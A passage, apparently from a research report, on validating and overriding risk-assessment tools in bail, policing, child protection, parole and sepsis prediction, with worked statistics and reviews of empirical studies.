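The recorded outcome is often a proxy for the event that matters. The sentencing studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed variously counted arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison, none of which is the same as crime. Suppose 20% of released people in each of two districts commit a new offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A tool that predicts arrest perfectly will give people in the first district twice the score, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and validating it against arrests will not reveal the problem.

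This problem is harder for child protection tools that predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Removals appear in the records, while much abuse never does. But removal is a decision made by the same kind of agency that uses the tool. If caseworkers used to remove children from poor families too readily, the tool will learn to predict those removals, and each one will count as a correct prediction. An abused child whom nobody noticed will count as safe. And if caseworkers who see a high score become more willing to remove the child, the score will help cause the removal it predicted.

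If the outcome used to validate a tool is a poor proxy for harm, more data will not correct the mismatch. An evaluator can test the tool against several outcomes that are imperfect for different reasons, such as removals, hospital admissions for injury and later reports. A tool that predicts removals well and injuries badly may be predicting what the agency does more than what happens to children.

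### When action prevents the outcome

Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. Suppose police flag 100 victims of domestic abuse as high risk, and 40 of them would be attacked again without help. Protective services prevent 30 of those attacks. The records then show only 10 attacks, so the police appear to have been wrong about 90 victims when they were wrong about 60.

Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) faced this problem when they studied police predictions in England and Wales in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*. Officers there go through a standard questionnaire, DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment), with the victim, then use the answers and their own judgement to predict whether serious abuse will recur.

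Grogger's 2024 presentation describes an earlier stage of this research, which used about 154,000 incidents between men and women in intimate relationships in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. The outcome was another call within 12 months for an incident with serious violence or a sexual offence. Before any correction, the officers' AUC was 0.515, and they failed to flag 88.8% of the cases in which serious abuse recurred. If the AUC rests on the high-risk flag alone, these figures imply that officers flagged about 11% of the cases that recurred and 8% of those that did not.

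To correct for cases where police intervention prevented the outcome, the researchers used causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates how much an intervention changes the outcome in each kind of case. The method compares cases that have similar records but differ in whether the police intervened. The researchers then used the recorded outcome, the intervention and its estimated effect to work out what would probably have happened without the intervention. As expected, there were more correct flags and fewer false ones after the correction, but Grogger still concluded that officers' skill was fairly low.

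The correction relies on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the later risk. If officers sent help to victims whose danger they sensed but did not record, the help will look less effective than it was, the correction will be too small, and the officers will seem worse than they are. Grogger calls the assumption strong but defends it because the data include the charges, the full questionnaire and a measure of how readily each officer flags cases, and because four ways of estimating who receives help gave similar results.

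Other results in the presentation suggest that successful prevention explains little of the poor accuracy. Grogger estimated that the protective services lowered the rate of serious repeat abuse by 0.7 percentage points, which he treats as no effect. Pressing charges lowered it by about five points, or 40% of the base rate.

The 2026 study also found that predictive performance was low, even after the correction, and in some cases worse than chance. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues' earlier *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* found the official predictions less accurate than a rule that used only the base rate. An AUC near 0.5 is stronger evidence of poor prediction than that comparison, because a rule that flags nobody can have high overall accuracy when the outcome is rare.

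In the Manchester data, officers tended to give too much weight to injuries and threats to kill the victim, and too little to the abuser's alcohol or drug problems, which did predict repeat abuse and were present in nearly 40% of incidents. Officers had little chance to learn because they got hardly any feedback on their predictions or training in risk assessment.

Grogger and colleagues found that using facts that the questionnaire does not record made higher-skill officers' predictions more accurate and lower-skill officers' predictions less accurate. A force that measured only the average effect across its officers would miss this difference.

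### Agreement with experts

Expert ratings avoid some of these problems. An expert can rate all 1,000 defendants from their files, including the 300 in jail, and nobody has to wait a year for the result. The evaluator then measures how often the tool and the expert agree.

Raw agreement is misleading when most cases are low risk. Suppose a tool and an expert each sort 100 cases into "high" and "low".

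| | Expert: high | Expert: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tool: low | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases. But a tool that called every case low would also agree with this expert 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The tool and the expert each rate 20% of cases "high". If their ratings were unrelated, both would rate a case "high" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "low" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Observed agreement is 80%, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, or a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance. A tool that rated every case "low" would have a kappa of 0.

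Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the tool and the expert agreed on 40 high and 40 low cases and disagreed on the other 20, with each rating 10 of those high, agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Two studies with different shares of high-risk cases can therefore report different kappas for equally consistent raters. With three or more bands, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing low with high more than confusing low with medium.

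The experts also have to agree with each other. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.4 on the same files, a tool that reaches 0.4 with each agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people assessed rather than between assessors. Most of the values that Fazel and colleagues collected for sentencing tools lay between 0.70 and 0.90, but they found only one relevant estimate for COMPAS and none for two other tools.

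High agreement between a tool and experts can show that the tool applies criteria much as trained people do. This is useful if the agency wants consistent ratings, or if the experts are reporting something visible in the file, such as whether it mentions a weapon. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the experts have not seen the tool's score, because otherwise they may have followed it.

Agreement with human ratings cannot establish that the ratings predict anything. A tool that reproduced the Manchester officers' flags exactly would have a kappa of 1 but an AUC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Specialists may do better than patrol officers, but expertise does not guarantee better predictions. Fazel and colleagues found no difference in AUC between purely statistical tools and those in which a trained assessor weighs a list of factors to reach a judgement.

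Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In the table above, the tool alone flags ten cases and the expert alone flags another ten. The tool is the better predictor if harm follows in five of its ten cases and two of the expert's, and the expert is better if those numbers are reversed. Kappa is 0.375 in both situations. A rating of "high" also does not correspond to any probability, so agreement with experts cannot provide the calibrated risk estimates required for a threshold. The same limits apply to a language model tested only against expert ratings.

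### Why validation has to be local

Even a sound validation applies only to the place and period it covered. The best-documented example is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Part of the gap between this result and Epic's claims came from the choice of outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*,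 one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Later studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model had widely varying results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUC of 0.65 and finds that chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of this research concerned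 its first-generation models.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The second version had a higher AUC than the first in every system, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

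Even with the better AUCs, hospitals needed different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and Emory would catch more but have more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% at each site, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

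The 60% figure excludes some sepsis cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

The second version's measured accuracy still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. They compared the same scores with three official definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.94 under the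 one used for hospital quality reporting. The 0.89 fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent predictive accuracy therefore came from scores produced after staff already suspected sepsis.

Validation results also depend on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compares two ways of evaluating a model that issues a new score every 15 minutes, using the same 31,951 hospital stays. The first method used only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. The second checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a recent score within eight hours. The AUC was 0.86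 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. There were six false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second. The second ratio is closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts would experience.

| Evaluation of version 2 | Retrained locally? | AUC per stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) |
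| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The comparison in the last column is unfair because Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local training and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay. They also tested muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. Muting is a common way to reduce the number of alerts staff receive, and Wong and colleagues had recommended it for that purpose. In this test, it lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

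### Why validation has to be repeated

A tool that passes a local test can still deteriorate through drift, a change over time in how scores relate to outcomes. Drift can occur when the mix of people being assessed changes, staff record things differently, or staff respond to the tool. Dutta and colleagues found no week-to-week drift, but they looked at less than six months. Wong and colleagues used data from just after each hospital switched to the new version.

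Small agencies will struggle to detect drift. If a tool gives 200 people a year a 10% risk, about 20 should have the outcome, but chance alone will often produce anything from 12 to 28. A rise in the true risk to 13% would probably go unnoticed for years. With 1,000 such people, the number would usually fall between 81 and 119 by chance, so the 130 cases expected at a 13% risk would stand out. Fazel and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 100 outcomes for any validation, which means about 1,000 cases at a 10% base rate.

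The tool's influence on care makes the figures harder to interpret. If sepsis becomes less common among patients with high scores, the model may have deteriorated, or its alerts may be prompting earlier, effective treatment. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate, because the usual research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. They would have preferred to run both versions without alerting staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

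## Are people's overrides more accurate than the tool?

Even a well-validated tool gets some cases wrong, and staff override it in the hope of catching them. Testing whether they succeed requires comparing what happened after their decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the tool. Researchers can't observe the second outcome when staff override the tool, because each case gets only one decision. Staff may also agree with the tool about a person's risk but override it because they are stricter or more lenient than local policy.

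### Comparing bail judges with the tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) deals with both problems in a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper, and the published abstract gives the same two headline results.

The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention only if the new-arrest score was 6. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

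The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, either of which the paper calls misconduct. A strict judge may see less misconduct simply because they release fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 17% of those commit misconduct. The researchers rank the defendants by the tool's score and ask what the misconduct rate would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. If she agrees with the tool's ranking and only prefers a different threshold, she released the same people, and the two rates match. Any gap reflects a disagreement about who is risky.

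Outcomes are missing for the people on the tool's list whom the judge detained (the selective labels problem again). The researchers estimate those outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges, as in the earlier validation example, since cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Here they extend the trend across judges to get a single estimate instead of a range. Suppose the records for the 80% of people with the lowest scores look like this.

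| Judge | Share of low scorers released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 13.0% |
| B | 90% | 13.3% |
| C | 95% | 13.6% |
| Estimate if all were released | 100% | 13.9% |

The misconduct rate rises by 0.3 points for every extra 5% released, so extrapolating to 100% gives 13.9% for the tool's whole list. The judge's rate of 17% is 3.1 points worse. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at enough thresholds to cover every judge's release rate, then adjusted for chance, because a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

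On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been had the tool made the decisions at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. A more sophisticated machine-learned model would have done better than 95% of the judges.

The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this result is less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 41% to 97%. Random release would produce the misconduct rate of defendants as a whole, which the researchers put at 14.7%, while the rate among the people judges released was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. That is possible, since some of them were there because they could not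 pay bail. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate for detained people could be anything from zero to about 20%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so a focus on the most serious crimes does not explain why these judges did worse.

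### What the better judges did differently

The researchers classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and the rest as high-skill. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher under the low-skill judges than under the tool, and 1.5 points lower under the high-skill judges.

The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool equally often and at similar scores, and they treated the facts used by the tool in much the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from those facts alone. The two models were about equally accurate, and both were slightly less accurate than the tool. The high-skill judges were more accurate than their model and the low-skill judges were less accurate than theirs, which suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used facts the tool did not have.

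Much of this private information is written down. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included details the tool didn't use, such as the exact charge, the defendant's address and phone number, and a pretrial officer's notes on aggravating factors like a threat to a victim.

Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor on file, although both predicted misconduct. In a survey, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and low-skill judges to demographic factors such as race.

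Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate did not measurably change.

Better prediction may not explain the whole difference between the groups. High-skill judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order pretrial supervision (by 12.8 points) and drug or alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points). If supervision and these conditions prevent misconduct, they account for part of the high-skill judges' advantage, but that part would still be measured as skill in choosing whom to release.

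### When the tool displays the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to test whether staff notice when a tool is wrong. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool flags the report for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

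The fault caused the tool to read some facts about families as zero, so it often displayed a score that was too low. Workers did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct facts in the county's data system. The county later recalculated the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and corrected scores, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

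Workers' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a report should have had a flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

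Workers found mistaken flags harder to resist. They investigated 57% of the reports the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated only about 45% of reports overall, so a mistaken flag may well have made an investigation more likely. But the mistakenly flagged reports also had fairly high corrected scores, which could explain some of the difference.

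In a second paper, the same researchers reanalysed the data with regression models (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found a slight automation bias, meaning a tendency to follow a tool when other available information shows it to be wrong, in cases where closing the report needed approval. They still concluded that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, and in particular avoided closing reports whose scores were too low.

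Neither analysis shows that the workers could predict harm better than a correctly functioning tool. Both compared workers' decisions with the tool's own corrected score, and workers could see the facts that the fault had left out. Later events provide some evidence. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others. But providing services is another decision by the same agency, and this outcome is available only for reports that workers chose to investigate.

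People do not always catch the same kind of mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The hotline workers, by contrast, were best at noticing scores that were too low.

### Upward and downward overrides in parole

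Parole officers in Georgia choose how closely to supervise people released from prison. A tool scores each person's risk from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision (1 to 5), high supervision (6 to 8) or specialised supervision (9 or 10). Officers can override the recommendation. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 parolees with scores just above or below a threshold between two levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them. The table gives the share arrested again within three years.

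| Recommended supervision | Officer followed it | Officer moved the person up | Officer moved the person down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

Parolees whom officers placed under closer supervision than the tool recommended were arrested less often than parolees with the same recommendation whose officers followed it. The gap was 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which other differences between parolees the researchers adjusted for. Downward overrides made no significant difference to arrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can tell who will benefit from closer supervision, and can save staff time on others without causing more crime.

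Officers did not choose at random whose level to change, so the lower arrest rate may not be an effect of supervision, although that conclusion treats it as one. According to the paper, parolees were randomly assigned to officers, which would make the officers' caseloads alike, but its main calculation compares people whose level an officer changed with those whose level stayed the same. On average, those moved up had more past arrests for violence but fewer felony arrests overall, and they were slightly older. Officers may have worried about how serious a new offence would be, while the study counted any new arrest, including for a misdemeanour. The adjustments account for recorded differences like these, but cannot account for what officers knew and did not write down.

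In the same figures, the officers' levels predicted rearrest slightly less accurately than the tool's. When people are grouped by the tool's recommendation, the rearrest rates are 54% at the standard level, 62% at the high level and 68% at the specialised level. When they are grouped by the level the officers chose, the rates are 57%, 62% and 65%, assuming that officers moved people one level at a time. The AUC is 0.55 for the tool's levels and 0.53 for the officers'. Both values are low partly because the sample includes only people near a threshold.

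Closer supervision could produce the same pattern even if the officers predicted well, by preventing arrests among the people they moved up. But its effect would have to be well above the paper's own estimate of 5 to 8 percentage points. If the people moved from high to specialised supervision really had the specialised group's 68% risk, closer supervision would have had to cut their arrest rate by 12 points to reach the observed 56%.

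An override can also be useful without being a good prediction. If closer supervision explains the whole difference between 63% and 56%, the officers picked people of only average risk for their level, but the extra supervision still helped those people. Downward overrides saved the state staff time without a noticeable rise in the arrest rate, whether because officers picked safer people or because lighter supervision did no harm.

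### Why the results differ

The hotline workers and the bail judges faced different kinds of error. When the Allegheny tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with the county as zero, a worker could open the family's file and find the missing records. The bail tool had no known fault of this kind, and a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will appear in court next month. The judges might well have noticed if a score had ignored a defendant's convictions, and the hotline workers might have done poorly against a tool with complete data.

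The groups also had different information. Besides the records, hotline workers had the call, in which someone described what was happening to the child. The bail judges generally decided before speaking to the defendant, the defence or the prosecutor. A court with longer hearings could give its judges more useful information that the tool lacks, but also more distractions.

Judges and hotline workers both have difficulty learning from experience. A judge who detains someone never finds out how that person would have behaved after release, and a hotline worker who closes a report may hear nothing more about the child. In the bail court, when someone was arrested for a serious crime while on pretrial release, the judge who handled the arrest was generally not the one who had released that person. Judges therefore saw dramatic failures, often from other judges' releases, but not the many releases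 that went well. This may help explain why the low-skill judges overreacted.

The comparison also depends on what is measured. The bail study measures misconduct, the only thing judges there may legally consider. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline workers properly consider other things too, such as available staff and recent investigations, so a worker can disagree with an accurate score and still make the right decision. Decisions can also be compared on fairness. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller under the workers' decisions than they would have been under the tool alone. In the bail court, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool, and the more accurate judges were generally among the fairer ones.

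### Can one policy suit staff of unequal skill?

The variation between the bail judges reflected more than luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after an adjustment for chance. The police officers in the domestic abuse research described earlier varied in a similar way. A result from one decision-maker may therefore not apply to another. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the study in which a bail tool did worse than the judge involved a single judge, who may have been unusually good.

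Agencies have no easy way to identify their best staff. Among the bail judges, neither years of experience nor how often they overrode the tool predicted skill. Only a past career in the police did, and judges who had one were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was one of eight traits tested, so the link could be a coincidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say one of the main gaps in the research is how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to such tools.

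Evidence from Allegheny County also gives little support to using seniority. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that workers caught wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared these workers with colleagues who started later. The senior workers followed the score less closely and investigated more reports, but the study found no evidence that they were better at correcting wrong scores. The county had few regular screeners to compare. Its *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found only 11 who handled many reports both before and after the tool's introduction. It found no significant change in how consistent their results were with one another.

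Most agencies don't have enough cases to measure each person's results directly. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered their estimates too imprecise to judge individuals reliably. If an agency allowed only its apparent top performers to override the tool, some of those chosen would merely have been lucky.

Letting only high-skill judges override the tool might also achieve less than one would expect. Based on the figures for the two groups, low-skill judges decided a little under four-fifths of the cases. Following the tool's ranking in every case would lower the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, compared with about 2.7 if only high-skill judges could depart from it. If misconduct among released defendants were all that mattered, a uniform ban on overrides would therefore achieve most of the gain in this court.

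The same ban on overrides would have caused harm in Allegheny County. Workers would have had to investigate every family the tool flagged by mistake and rely on scores that were too low for other children. Courts also need someone who can override the tool when a record is missing or wrong, even if their judges predict badly.

No single level of discretion is right for everyone, but a policy can limit the reasons for overriding instead of who may override. Anyone could correct a factual error. An agency could also accept reasons that predict outcomes in its own records, such as the aggravating factors in the bail reports, and reject those that don't, such as a missing phone number. It could test these reasons on the pooled cases of all its staff, which takes far less data per person than ranking staff individually. Such a rule should restrain the weaker judges more than the better ones, because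 the weaker judges relied more on uninformative facts. It would also block good judgement that a skilled judge cannot put into words, and none of these studies measures how much of the better judges' advantage depends on such judgement.

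## Do decisions improve when people are shown the score?

The judges, hotline workers and parole officers in the previous section all had a tool, so their records cannot show how they would have decided without one. An agency can find out by showing the score in randomly chosen cases and hiding it in the rest. Researchers have run such trials in bail hearings and child protection.

### A bail court that hid half the scores

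A trial in Dane County randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, using counts from their 2024 preprint.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
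| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge departed from the tool | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 10 points. The share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed, because the judge departed from the tool less often in both directions, toward cash bail and away from it.

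Seeing the scores did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. Neither false positives (here, needless cash bail) nor false negatives (a signature bond followed by a new arrest) changed significantly, and the results were similar for missed hearings and violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, but the estimates cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

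### How randomising solves the missing-outcome problem

Nobody can count the false positives in either group because of the selective labels problem, but randomising makes it possible to measure the difference in false positives between the groups. Suppose a larger trial produced the following figures.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Signature bond, arrested again (false negatives) | 150 | 145 |
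| Signature bond, not arrested again | 600 | 615 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |
| False positives if 700 in each group would have stayed out of trouble | 100 | 85 |
| False positives if 800 in each group would have stayed out of trouble | 200 | 185 |

Random assignment made the two groups similar, so about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Per 1,000 cases, the judge correctly released 15 more of these people when the scores were visible, which means 15 fewer false positives. The judge also made five fewer false negatives, so showing the scores prevented 20 errors. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing whether the judge made 230 errors or 330.

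The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This could be wrong if a judge told a defendant "the computer says you will be back" and hearing that changed how the person behaved. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change decisions in the others. If the judge learned from the visible scores what a risky record looks like, and used that knowledge in cases with hidden scores, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

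### The tool and a language model on their own

The tool never set bail by itself in Dane County, but the cases in which the judge disagreed with it show part of what would have happened if it had. Outcomes are on record for the 195 people in the hidden group whom the judge released although the tool recommended cash bail. If a quarter of them were rearrested, the same rate as in the whole trial, the tool would have been right about 49 of them and would have imposed needless cash bail on the other 146.

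Outcomes are missing for the 89 people who got cash bail although the tool recommended a signature bond. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the tool alone would have made 57 more false positives than the judge. The comparison of total errors is much less certain. On the same figures, the tool would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge. If a third of the 195 had been arrested again, it might have made fewer than the judge.

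Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated from the trial that the tool alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. Most comparisons of missed arrests showed no significant difference. The tool's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for violent arrests, but not for new arrests in general.

Which of the two did better therefore depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the judge was reliably better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. In the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, this threshold is 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent arrests. The tool was not reliably better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, so the trial doesn't clearly show which did better for someone who considers a new arrest worse than a needless cash bail.

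Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the PSA uses and asked for a decision with reasons. Following its decisions, like following the PSA's recommendations, would have led to far more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, without consistently reducing missed arrests.

This is a narrow test of language models, since Llama 3 received no case notes or information from the courtroom. It was instructed to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release, but the prompt did not specify how much each should count. The model's harshness may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold as much as poor prediction.

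The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best one they found was to show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Following this rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

The Dane County results appear to contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which a bail tool outperformed about 90% of judges. Much of the conflict comes from how each study treats a harsh threshold. The next table uses the 1,000 invented defendants from the first section, 190 of whom would miss court, and adds an invented judge.

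| Who decides | Given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors | Missed court among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 130 | 120 | 250 | 15% |
| Tool, cash bail for the high band | 200 | 120 | 110 | 230 | 14% |
| Tool, cash bail for the high and medium bands | 500 | 360 | 50 | 410 | 10% |

The tool ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, and it makes fewer errors when it sets cash bail for as many people as the judge does. With a lower threshold, it makes far more errors than the judge.

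Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, as in the first two rows. The Dane County researchers compared the judge with the county's actual formula. The formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the hidden cases, while the judge imposed it in 25.2%. Their result is the relevant one for a county deciding whether to let that formula set bail, but it does not show how well the PSA's scores would do if the county raised the threshold until the formula recommended cash bail no more often than the judge imposed it.

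The trial's single judge may also resemble the 10% of judges who did better than the tool in Angelova and colleagues' study. That study did not compare decisions with and without the tool, so its judges might have done better or worse without it.

### A child protection trial with hospital records

The largest reported benefits come from a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The teams could see a score for a random half of the families, which estimated each child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20.

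The score summarised the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

If a family was reported again, it stayed in its original group. According to Grimon and Mills, a trial of a similar tool elsewhere randomised teams by day instead, so a family's score could be hidden in one meeting and shown in the next. This made long-term effects harder to detect, and the pandemic also disrupted that trial.

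The agency itself decides whether to investigate or remove a child, so Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Average per child, score hidden | Change when shown | p-value |
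|---|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance-related visits | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

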